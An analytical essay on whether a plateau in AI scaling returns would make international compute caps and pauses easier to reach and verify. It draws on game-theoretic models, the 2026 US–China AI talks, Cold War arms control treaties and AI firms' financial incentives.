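| Every chance of catastrophe halves | 1.05 | 17.8 months | Never starts |
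| Control is worth a quarter less and the chances halve | 0.98 | 13.7 months | Never starts |
| Control is worth half as much and the chances halve | 0.90 | 6.0 months | About month 23 |

An agreement is much easier to reach when control of AI is worth less. If it is worth half as much and the danger stays the same, a country gains nothing by breaking out of the agreement, even if its rivals don't respond, so the countries need no inspectors. But a fall in the danger hinders agreement even more than a smaller prize helps it. When the chances of catastrophe halve, a race looks more tolerable and a breakout looks safer, so the countries need more monitoring but are willing to accept less of it.

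Premise 4 therefore holds for states only if a plateau reduces the value of being ahead by enough to offset the loss of fear about catastrophe. It could easily fail to do so, because a government can lose that fear as soon as progress disappoints and still want the better model for its army, spies or prestige.

In Gan's model, cooperation also depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. Gan's scenario gives unrestrained development a 75% chance of catastrophe, much higher than the risks in the example. If the chance is 25% and the payoffs use the resulting risks, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. But at 75%, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart it, so the threat to restart isn't credible. Six months of safety research make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then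 possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

In a complete plateau, further development brings neither control nor danger. Each country then saves money by stopping, whether or not its rival stops, so both would stop without a treaty.

### A slower clock

Flat returns could also slow the shrinking of the window. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends on compute raised to a power called the research elasticity, so

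growth of research capacity = elasticity × growth of compute

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the elasticity is 0.5, so research capacity doubles every year. If the elasticity were 0.1, it would double only every five years. At that slower rate, a secret programme launched two years into a pause would have only a small advantage over one launched on the first day.

Gan did not run the model at an elasticity of 0.1. The closest published variation has the opposite effect, because it assumes compute doubles every three months, which makes the last workable date earlier, moving it from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If Gan's equations are refitted at 0.1 with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, the window shrinks only to about 10.4 months after two years. It would take almost seven years to fall below 6.9 months, long after a three-year pause had ended.

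This derivation favors the plateau argument in two ways. First, the elasticity measures how much faster research goes when researchers have more compute of every kind, including compute for experiments, not how much a larger training run improves a model. Larger runs could stop improving models while experiments remained as useful as ever. Second, the AI Futures Model's estimate that ten times the experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold implies an elasticity of 0.4. At that elasticity, research capacity doubles every 15 months, only slightly slower than in Gan's example.

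The scenario is far from a plateau in other ways. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and at full speed AI surpasses the best human experts 18 months later. Lowering the elasticity slows the growth of research capacity but does not change that 18-month period. When Gan tests a 36-month period instead, the last workable date moves only to month 19.1, so the length of the period has little effect on that date. It may have more effect on the payoffs, which Gan did not change in that test.

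A window that shrinks slowly also doesn't help if it is too short for an agreement on the first day. If the chances of catastrophe halve and nothing else changes, the countries need a window of 17.8 months and have 12.

### When the follower draws level

A long plateau would probably let the follower catch up, since the leader would have few new methods for staying ahead. Gan finds that similar rivals find it harder to agree. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch a halted leader in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the pause never starts if monitoring is priced as it was there.

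Once two countries have equal models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. Whether they can sustain an agreement depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a breakout must gain 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, cooperation never starts. A plateau could help because a six-month lead matters less when six months bring little progress. But the payoffs already include this reduction in the prize, so an advocate who lists it as a separate benefit would be counting it twice.

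Export controls on chips keep rivals unequal for longer. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Keeping new methods secret has a larger effect, since halving the rate at which they spread raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Both measures also give the follower a grievance, which the model doesn't include.

### The price of inspections

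A plateau would do little to make monitoring easier, and the difficulty of monitoring can decide whether an agreement starts at all. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways for one state to check another's AI programme, assuming the state being checked is well funded and trying to cheat. They concluded that verification is probably feasible, but that the vast majority of the methods need years of research first. Physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in.

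The hardest part is proving that a known data centre is not training a large model. In one method, the operator registers what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. The other side checks the register by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both governments trust, but no such data centre exists. Scher and Thiergart think a simpler method is especially promising. Engineers would limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity for text answers but not for the much larger data flows that joint training needs. This requires physical access but no access to the other side's code.

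Large training runs can also spread across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. A plateau helps with inspection only by giving governments time, which they could use to design and test tamper-resistant devices. For some devices, this could take less than two years.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets a country reveals by letting inspectors in. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this exposure a main reason why arms control is rare. An inspector who can tell whether a military data centre is training a model may also learn what else the army does there, and that information is just as valuable in a plateau.

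### The US–China talks of 2026

In 2026, when AI was improving faster than before, the United States and China discussed AI at three summits and agreed on a few things, none of which limits training. Apart from the record of past arms treaties, this is the best available evidence on premise 4.

At the Beijing summit in May, the two leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Stan (2026) writes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on safeguards at that stage.

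At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

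In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement.

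The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

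By early December the two countries had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and an understanding about military decisions, but they had announced no compute cap, pause, conditional halt or inspections. In Gan's model this is a case of zero monitoring, where an agreement holds only if neither side gains by breaking it. That condition may hold for an incident channel, but it is doubtful for autonomous weapons, because the side that takes humans out of the decision may react faster.

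Low stakes are a poor explanation for these talks. Governments that saw little value in better AI would have had little reason to keep fighting over chips. Yet three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained.

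Alarm explains the timing of the talks better than low returns do. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the two countries planned to discuss the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions of competing over them. The dialogue was their first on AI since Trump returned to office in January 2025. They held no such talks in 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, and agreed to them in May 2026, about three months after the loss began to fall quickly. This is the opposite of what premise 4 implies, but it is one case with many other causes, including a trade truce and a series of friendly summits, and overall capability was also rising fast in 2025.

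The evidence for alarm is very uneven. Xi has repeatedly asked for human control, but *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, a September news report, describes Trump as repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If they were right, Washington was afraid of losing the race, and that fear can lead a government to negotiate without making it willing to stop.

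Alarm probably put AI on the agenda, and the two sides could probably agree on the terms because they demanded so little. A dialogue and an incident channel require neither country to give up a training run or admit an inspector. This fits premise 4 in a narrow sense, but returns to scaling had nothing to do with why the terms were easy to accept. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether either government would accept a binding compute cap if larger training runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Judging by the chip dispute, the US government, at least, would first have to stop caring about its lead.

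## Arms control treaties on weapons that had lost value

The US–China talks cover only a few months. Past arms treaties provide a longer record for testing premise 4, the claim that parties accept limits more readily when they lose less by doing so. If the premise holds for states, governments should mostly have given up weapons that were worth little to them. Several well-known treaties fit this pattern, and at least two do not. The ban on biological weapons seems to fit well, but it also had the worst violation. The Soviet Union signed it while expanding the largest biological weapons programme anyone has ever had.

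### Weapons that governments thought they could do without

During the Cold War the superpowers agreed to put no nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, and to keep military bases out of Antarctica. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that neither side then had a cost-effective plan for a major weapons system in any of these places. Both could comply by carrying on as they were, and for decades nobody reported a breach. In 2024, however, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and putting it in orbit would break the ban.

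Biological weapons were a harder case because the United States already had them. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. The administration expected growing public criticism of the programme and had also received advice that the weapons were not worth keeping. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited uses. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks. Some soldiers had valued the weapons more highly. In 1964 a retired head of the programme said that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. But the United States had nuclear weapons for that purpose, and on 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare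 and limited research to defence.

Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the weapons for every country that joined, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the country was starting a massive expansion of its own programme at the time. According to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the programme had relied on natural germs until about 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet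 Union collapsed.

The United States judged that biological weapons had little value, but the Soviet Union disagreed, so no one could infer from the American view what the Soviet Union would do. A new method was also about to make the weapons more powerful. An AI treaty signed during a plateau could fail in the same way if one country believed that larger training runs no longer improved models and the other had just found a way to make them work.

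The CIA kept a small stock of anthrax, smallpox and other agents in defiance of Nixon's order, and Wampler thinks revelations of this kind probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. The stock came to light only in 1975, too late to have started the Soviet expansion, but the revelations may have helped to keep it going, because Soviet officials suspected that the United States had never really stopped its own programme.

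Missile defence is the other usual example of a limit on something of doubtful worth. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each superpower two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. In an article reprinted in the same volume as Chayes and Chayes's *On Compliance*, Downs and colleagues judge that neither side had the technology or the budget for a major system. The Soviet Union had a sparse defence around Moscow, and the United States had announced a thin one in 1967, meant to stop a Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

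American officials still saw some value in missile defence, though. Nixon decided to deploy a modified system, Safeguard, even as the defence budget tightened, according to the State Department's history of the period. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the administration wanted several things from the treaty, including stability and a military advantage. Still, the United States turned out to give up little. Its one site opened in 1975, and Congress closed it within months.

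Downs and colleagues predicted in 1996 that as missile defence improved, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would forbid more of what the United States wanted to build, and that the pressure on the treaty would come from the United States because Russia was too weak to punish a breach. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the treaty had lasted 30 years and survived a serious dispute. Chayes and Chayes note that Washington accused Moscow of egregious violations and pressed hard for a remedy, but did not abandon the agreement. A limit on a weak technology can evidently last a long time if the technology stays weak.

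### Limits that left another way open

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American military leaders still valued testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that a vigorous underground programme continued. The programme did continue, and each superpower carried out roughly two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing.

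The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty required little sacrifice from its parties, even though they valued nuclear testing highly, because they could still test underground. The treaty did little to slow weapons development, but it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world. France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground for years. A limit that requires little sacrifice can therefore be worth having for a reason other than the one its keenest supporters had in mind. Anyone proposing a compute cap that developers can easily work around would need to name a similar side benefit.

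Limits on missiles left an even wider gap. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both countries could still add submarine-launched missiles and improve the quality of their weapons. The next agreement, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, because it allowed 40% more land-based missiles with multiple warheads and permitted cruise missiles on bombers. A limit on FLOP would leave a similar gap, because it would not count improvements in algorithms.

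The American nuclear testing moratorium of 1992 is the closest parallel to a pause during a plateau. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and its weapons designers could learn only a little from another. Officials still saw some value in testing, mainly to check that old warheads were safe and reliable. President George H. W. Bush objected to the restrictions but signed the spending bill containing them. The law stopped testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 tests after that, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and none of the 15 tests took place. The weapons laboratories turned to supercomputer simulations and to experiments too small to start a chain reaction.

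The moratorium lasted more than 30 years, much longer than the original law required. But when Clinton asked the Senate to make the ban permanent by ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Senate refused in 1999, even though the United States had no tests planned. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and they wanted to keep the option of testing in case old warheads developed faults. This is a difficulty for premise 4, because a party can be content to stop but unwilling to give up the right to start again, as a compute cap would require.

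### Weapons that still mattered

In 1922 admirals judged a navy's strength by its battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty nevertheless capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 tons for Japan, and 175,000 tons each for France and Italy. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, halted most new construction for ten years, and required countries to scrap many ships.

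The governments still valued battleships, but competing in them was becoming very expensive. A battleship was useful to Britain largely because other countries had them. If every navy gives up a fifth of its fleet, each loses many ships but little security. Premise 4 is therefore too simple if "cost" means the value of the thing a treaty limits. Each country can lose far less than that when all of them accept the limit, during rapid progress as well as in a plateau.

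Competition then moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty allowed any number of them up to 10,000 tons and with guns up to 8 inches, and the navies built many ships at the size limit. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cap on numbers in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 set one for the three largest navies, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

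Some countries also broke the rules while they were in force. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers, converted from battlecruisers, weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. They also list the Japanese battleship Yamato, which was 95% heavier than announced, but this is weaker evidence because Japan began building it in 1937, when the treaty no longer applied.

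The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the worst fit for premise 4. It eliminated every American and Soviet land-based missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including Pershing II missiles that the United States had deployed in Europe only four years earlier. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in Europe during the negotiations, publicly opposed the deal. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles.

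Two arguments could still support the premise. Both sides kept missiles on submarines and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets, so they lost less than the number of missiles given up suggests. Downs and colleagues also compare the cuts with what a Soviet political system about to disappear would have built, and doubt that the big treaties of this period were as demanding as they look. This objection is fair for the reductions of 1990 and 1991 but less persuasive for a treaty signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

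### Why easy treaties are well kept

*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne 2020) summarises the strategist Colin Gray's general explanation for this mixed record. Gray thought that the political hostility that drives countries to arm also prevents them from agreeing to disarm. If relations become friendly, agreement is easy but hardly matters any more. Gray called this the arms control paradox, in which arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", and set it out at length in his 1992 book *House of Cards*.

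Premise 4 and Gray's paradox both predict treaties that do little, but Gray attributes this to the relationship between the countries more than to the value of the weapon. If Gray is right, a scaling plateau would not bring the United States and China much closer to a binding agreement, because they would still be rivals over chips, trade and Taiwan.

The paradox is also hard to test, because a critic can dismiss any successful treaty as unimportant. The Washington treaty held back battleship construction for more than a decade among countries that distrusted each other, which is hard to call either impossible or trivial. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, replies to Gray that arms control is still useful, partly because it now includes information exchanges, verification and other confidence-building measures. Gray's successors are unconvinced, and National Institute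 for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

Downs and colleagues come closer to the economic argument for compute limits. They responded to scholars, including Chayes and Chayes, who had found that countries generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. Chayes and Chayes traced most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and social or economic changes outside a government's control. They favoured persuasion and technical help over sanctions.

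Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is generally good but suspect a selection effect. Countries choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones that require little. A treaty's depth is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway, and high compliance may simply reflect a lack of depth.

Their example is a trade agreement between two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%. Each is tempted to cheat by raising its tariff while the other keeps its own low. To deter this, each threatens to return to high tariffs for a time if the other cheats. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% requires a threat lasting only two periods. The deepest cut the countries can sustain, even with a threat to punish forever, is about 37%. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper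 treaties require harsher punishment.

This supports premise 4 but weakens the overall argument. Countries seem to accept limits more readily when the limits require little change, and they keep to them because the treaties barely affect what anyone does. If American and Chinese developers had stopped increasing the size of their training runs anyway, we could not tell from near-perfect compliance with a cap whether it could hold when larger runs became attractive again.

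The same pattern appears outside arms control. According to Downs and colleagues, most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol. One economic analysis they cite found that the protocol formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make.

### When inspection is the obstacle

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see the main difficulty as inspections revealing too much. Mutual inspections could spare countries the expense of arms races, and inspectors' salaries are trivial compared with the price of weapons. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal.

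Their model has one country that might arm and another that watches it. If the first country admits no inspectors, so that the second relies on spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ · [λ + τ · (1 − λ)] · S ≥ δ · λ · G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other country detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off the country would be with the new weapon than if the deal had broken down. S is what the two countries together save by having a deal, all of which can go to rewarding the country that stays unarmed. δ discounts later gains. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

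If δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.1, S is 2 and G is 10, the deal needs a 39% chance of detection in each period. If the weapon becomes half as valuable and nothing else changes, 11% is enough. But a less valuable weapon also makes an arms race less harmful, so the countries save less by avoiding one. If S halves as well, the deal needs 33%, only a little less than the original 39%. If G falls to 1, arming costs more than it is worth. Coe and Vaynman leave such cases out of their analysis because the countries don't need a treaty.

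When spies and satellites cannot monitor compliance well enough, countries need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. On their account, the chance of a deal depends most on how much else inspectors would see, and the weapon's value matters mainly when countries cannot let inspectors in.

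In negotiations between the world wars, the powers capped battleships but not aircraft, which were harder to verify. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count battleships, because they were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in the open. It expected to miss small excesses in tonnage and catch large ones, which is roughly what happened. A limit on aircraft would have required intrusive inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain feared that such inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

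A Cold War comparison is even better because it involves much the same weapons. In 1964, an American proposal to freeze strategic missiles failed. The similar SALT talks succeeded eight years later, although the missiles had not lost their value. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without permission.

INF missiles moved around on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round, it proposed continuous access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspectors mainly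 to hide waste and incompetence.

The table sets the value of each weapon beside the parties' ability to check.

| Agreement | Value to the parties at the time | How they could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | High | Spies and press reports | Battleship limits lasted until 1936; navies built more cruisers |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | High, but with a good substitute | Their own sensors | Tests moved underground |
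| Seabed treaty, 1971 | Very low | Observation at sea | No known major breach |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Hardly at all | Secret Soviet expansion |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Doubtful, later rising | Satellites | American withdrawal in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | Inspectors and satellites | Missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |

Two of the agreements covered weapons of high value and largely held for years, while the worst failure involved a weapon that one side had already given up. The ability to check compliance distinguishes the failure from the other cases better than the weapon's value does. But six cases are too few to settle the matter, and several other things changed at the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise changed Soviet policy before the INF Treaty, and New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, on a 2026 book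 by Vaynman, describes how domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. Fear may also have played a part, but Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms and near-accidents made governments much more willing to negotiate.

### Whether shallow treaties grow deeper

Supporters of a modest agreement can reply that it is only a start. The 1963 test ban allowed underground tests, a 1974 treaty limited their size, and by 1996 most countries had signed a ban on all nuclear tests. The Montreal Protocol began with cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that industry could accept, and its members later tightened it into an almost complete phase-out. The superpowers refused inspectors in the 1960s, but by 1988 each had inspectors living near the other's missile plants. A compute cap that forbids little could likewise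 give governments a register of chips, some trained inspectors and the habit of talking to each other.

Downs and colleagues would accept that treaties can deepen, but they expect enforcement to grow with them. World trade rules are their best example. Under the old system, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed to open their markets further in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Members of the biological weapons ban did not take that step. They spent years negotiating a monitoring system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted the system could detect cheating and feared it would put US defensive research and companies' confidential information at risk.

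A shallow agreement is a promising start if it includes the procedures that a deeper one would need. Governments might learn how to run a stricter cap later from a cap with inspections, but they would learn very little from one that relied on declarations because nobody expected cheating during a plateau.

Rules on oil tankers are a more encouraging example. Chayes and Chayes describe how international rules from 1954 onwards limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water. Compliance was poor because nobody could easily measure what a ship released at sea, and stricter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive for operators, but any port official could see whether a ship had them, and almost all new ships complied. The more expensive rule worked better because it was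 easier to check. The comparison with arms control is limited, because tanker owners are not rival armies and a ship without the right tanks was hard to hide.

### What carries over to compute

Large data centres resemble battleships in some ways. They are huge, take about two years to build, and are visible from satellites, so a limit on building them would be comparatively easy to verify. A limit on their use would be harder to verify, as with aircraft factories, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. The method that Scher and Thiergart favoured, limiting the connections between groups of chips, is meant to give inspectors a physical feature they can see, like the ballast tanks.

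The comparison with weapons fails because chips have large civilian uses. Pershing missiles had none, so the INF Treaty could eliminate their whole class without disturbing the economy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to end a costly competition in a military technology but do not want to limit its valuable civilian uses. The civilian uses of chips are far larger than the military ones, so a hardware cap would stay expensive even if scaling plateaued.

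Biological weapons are a better precedent for compute limits than missiles, because vaccine makers and weapons makers can use the same equipment. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has facilities and expertise that could serve a weapons programme. The 1972 convention therefore banned the use of such equipment for weapons but not the equipment itself. A cap on training runs also restricts how equipment is used, with the advantage of a numerical limit. But it shares the convention's weakness, because inspectors have to find out what people are doing with permitted equipment, which may involve military and commercial secrets.

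Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party inspect each country and report only whether it is complying, but both sides would have to trust the inspector. In the 1990s the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq and used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for his security, and the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons. A government with no secret training run might refuse to open its military data centres for similar reasons, and its rival might conclude that it was hiding one.

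A plateau may help most with sites that inspectors cannot enter. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided thorough monitoring of civilian plants and almost none of military bases, and argue that such gaps can be acceptable if enough remains visible to deter cheating. An AI agreement might cover commercial data centres and leave out some military ones. As long as larger training runs yielded little, so would a secret run at an uninspected military site, and each side could tolerate the gap. In 1972, American officials thought the gap in the biological weapons ban was tolerable for much the same reason, but Soviet scientists were already working on the methods that would make it dangerous.

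## Why AI firms resist limits even when returns fall

Companies carry out most of the largest training runs and can lobby against a limit before governments adopt it. If premise 4 holds for them, they should object less to a cap when the runs it forbids would earn them little. But they have at least six reasons to fight a limit, and most of these depend only partly on how much a larger run improves a model.

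| Reason for resistance | What falling returns do to it |
|---|---|
| A small gain can still decide rank among rivals | Little, until a run costs more than the revenue it wins |
| Share prices and loans assume growth | Strengthen it at first, then weaken it once investors have adjusted |
| Companies have already bought or ordered chips and data centres | Weaken it for a cap on training runs, but can strengthen it for a hardware cap |
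| The same chips serve customers and experiments | Weaken it for a cap on training runs, and leave it for a hardware cap |
| One rule may lead to stricter ones | Leave it |
| A few companies bear the costs and everyone shares the benefits | Leave the imbalance, but lower the stakes |

### Rank among rivals

Suppose two companies with equally good models each make $10 billion a year. A larger training run costs $4 billion and improves a model too little to bring new customers to AI, but a company that trains alone takes $5 billion of revenue from its rival. It then makes $11 billion, and the rival makes $5 billion. If both train, no revenue moves and each makes $6 billion. Each company does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train, even though each would make $10 billion if neither did.

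A plateau changes little as long as customers pick the best model, even if its lead is narrow. The training run stops being worthwhile only when it shifts less than $4 billion in business, for example because customers no longer notice the difference between models and choose by price.

In this example a common cap would leave each company $4 billion better off. Rivalry therefore explains why a company won't stop alone, but it would explain opposition to a common cap only if the company expects to win the race or doubts that the others will obey. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

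### Share prices and loans

Investors pay for profits that they expect years from now. In the simplest formula, a share is worth

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which dividends grow. With a dividend of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the share is worth $33. If growth falls to 3%, it is worth $20. Few AI developers pay dividends, but their valuations depend on expected growth in much the same way.

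A plateau would lower expected growth with or without a limit. Once investors had accepted that, a cap on larger training runs would reduce an AI company's share price little further. Companies have more reason to resist a cap earlier, when managers know that large runs are disappointing and investors do not, because accepting it without complaint might reveal the problem. Companies that are about to sell shares have the most to lose. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a total market worth $30 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) says Altman thought OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company, which suggests that public shareholders can make caution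 harder.

Debt can make a company more eager for large training runs as returns get worse. Suppose a company owes $50 billion and its assets have fallen to $45 billion because AI revenue has disappointed. One last large run would cost $5 billion and has a 4% chance of adding $100 billion. The run loses $1 billion on average. But the shareholders would get nothing if the company closed today, and would have $90 billion after the debt was repaid if the run succeeded, so they gain $3.6 billion on average while the lenders lose $4.6 billion. A compute cap would forbid this gamble, so the shareholders might fight it hard, though the lenders would welcome it.

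### Chips that companies have bought or ordered

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is far more than the price of larger training runs.

Money already spent should not affect a company's view of a limit, since the company cannot get it back either way. Commitments can affect it, because the company still has to find the money to pay them. Suppose a company owes $4 billion a year for a data centre that brings in $6 billion, and a hardware cap would idle chips that earn $1 billion of that. The company would still make a profit of $1 billion a year. If a plateau first cuts the revenue to $4.5 billion, the same cap turns a $500 million profit into a $500 million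 loss. The cap takes away $1 billion in both cases, but a company that may be unable to pay its creditors has more reason to fight it.

A cap on training runs threatens these commitments much less. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent many of their chips to others, so they lose only if their customers rent fewer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining capacity. A developer that short of chips could easily use any freed by a training cap to serve customers, and in a plateau it would give up less by moving them from training.

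Rules that use up computing power, such as monitoring requirements, would take just as much of it if larger pretraining runs stopped being worthwhile. OpenAI now has automated systems watch its models during reinforcement learning and testing, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If 50,000 chips do work that needs monitoring, the monitoring takes about 10,000 more, which then can't serve customers or run experiments.

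### Stricter rules and concentrated costs

A company may oppose a cheap rule because it fears the rule will lead to an expensive one. Suppose a cap on training runs would cost a company $2 billion during rapid progress and $100 million in a plateau, and adopting it would create a 20% chance of a later hardware cap that would cost the company $10 billion in either case. The total expected cost is $4 billion during rapid progress and $2.1 billion in a plateau. The plateau therefore cuts the direct cost of the training cap by 95% but reduces the company's financial reason to resist it by only about half.

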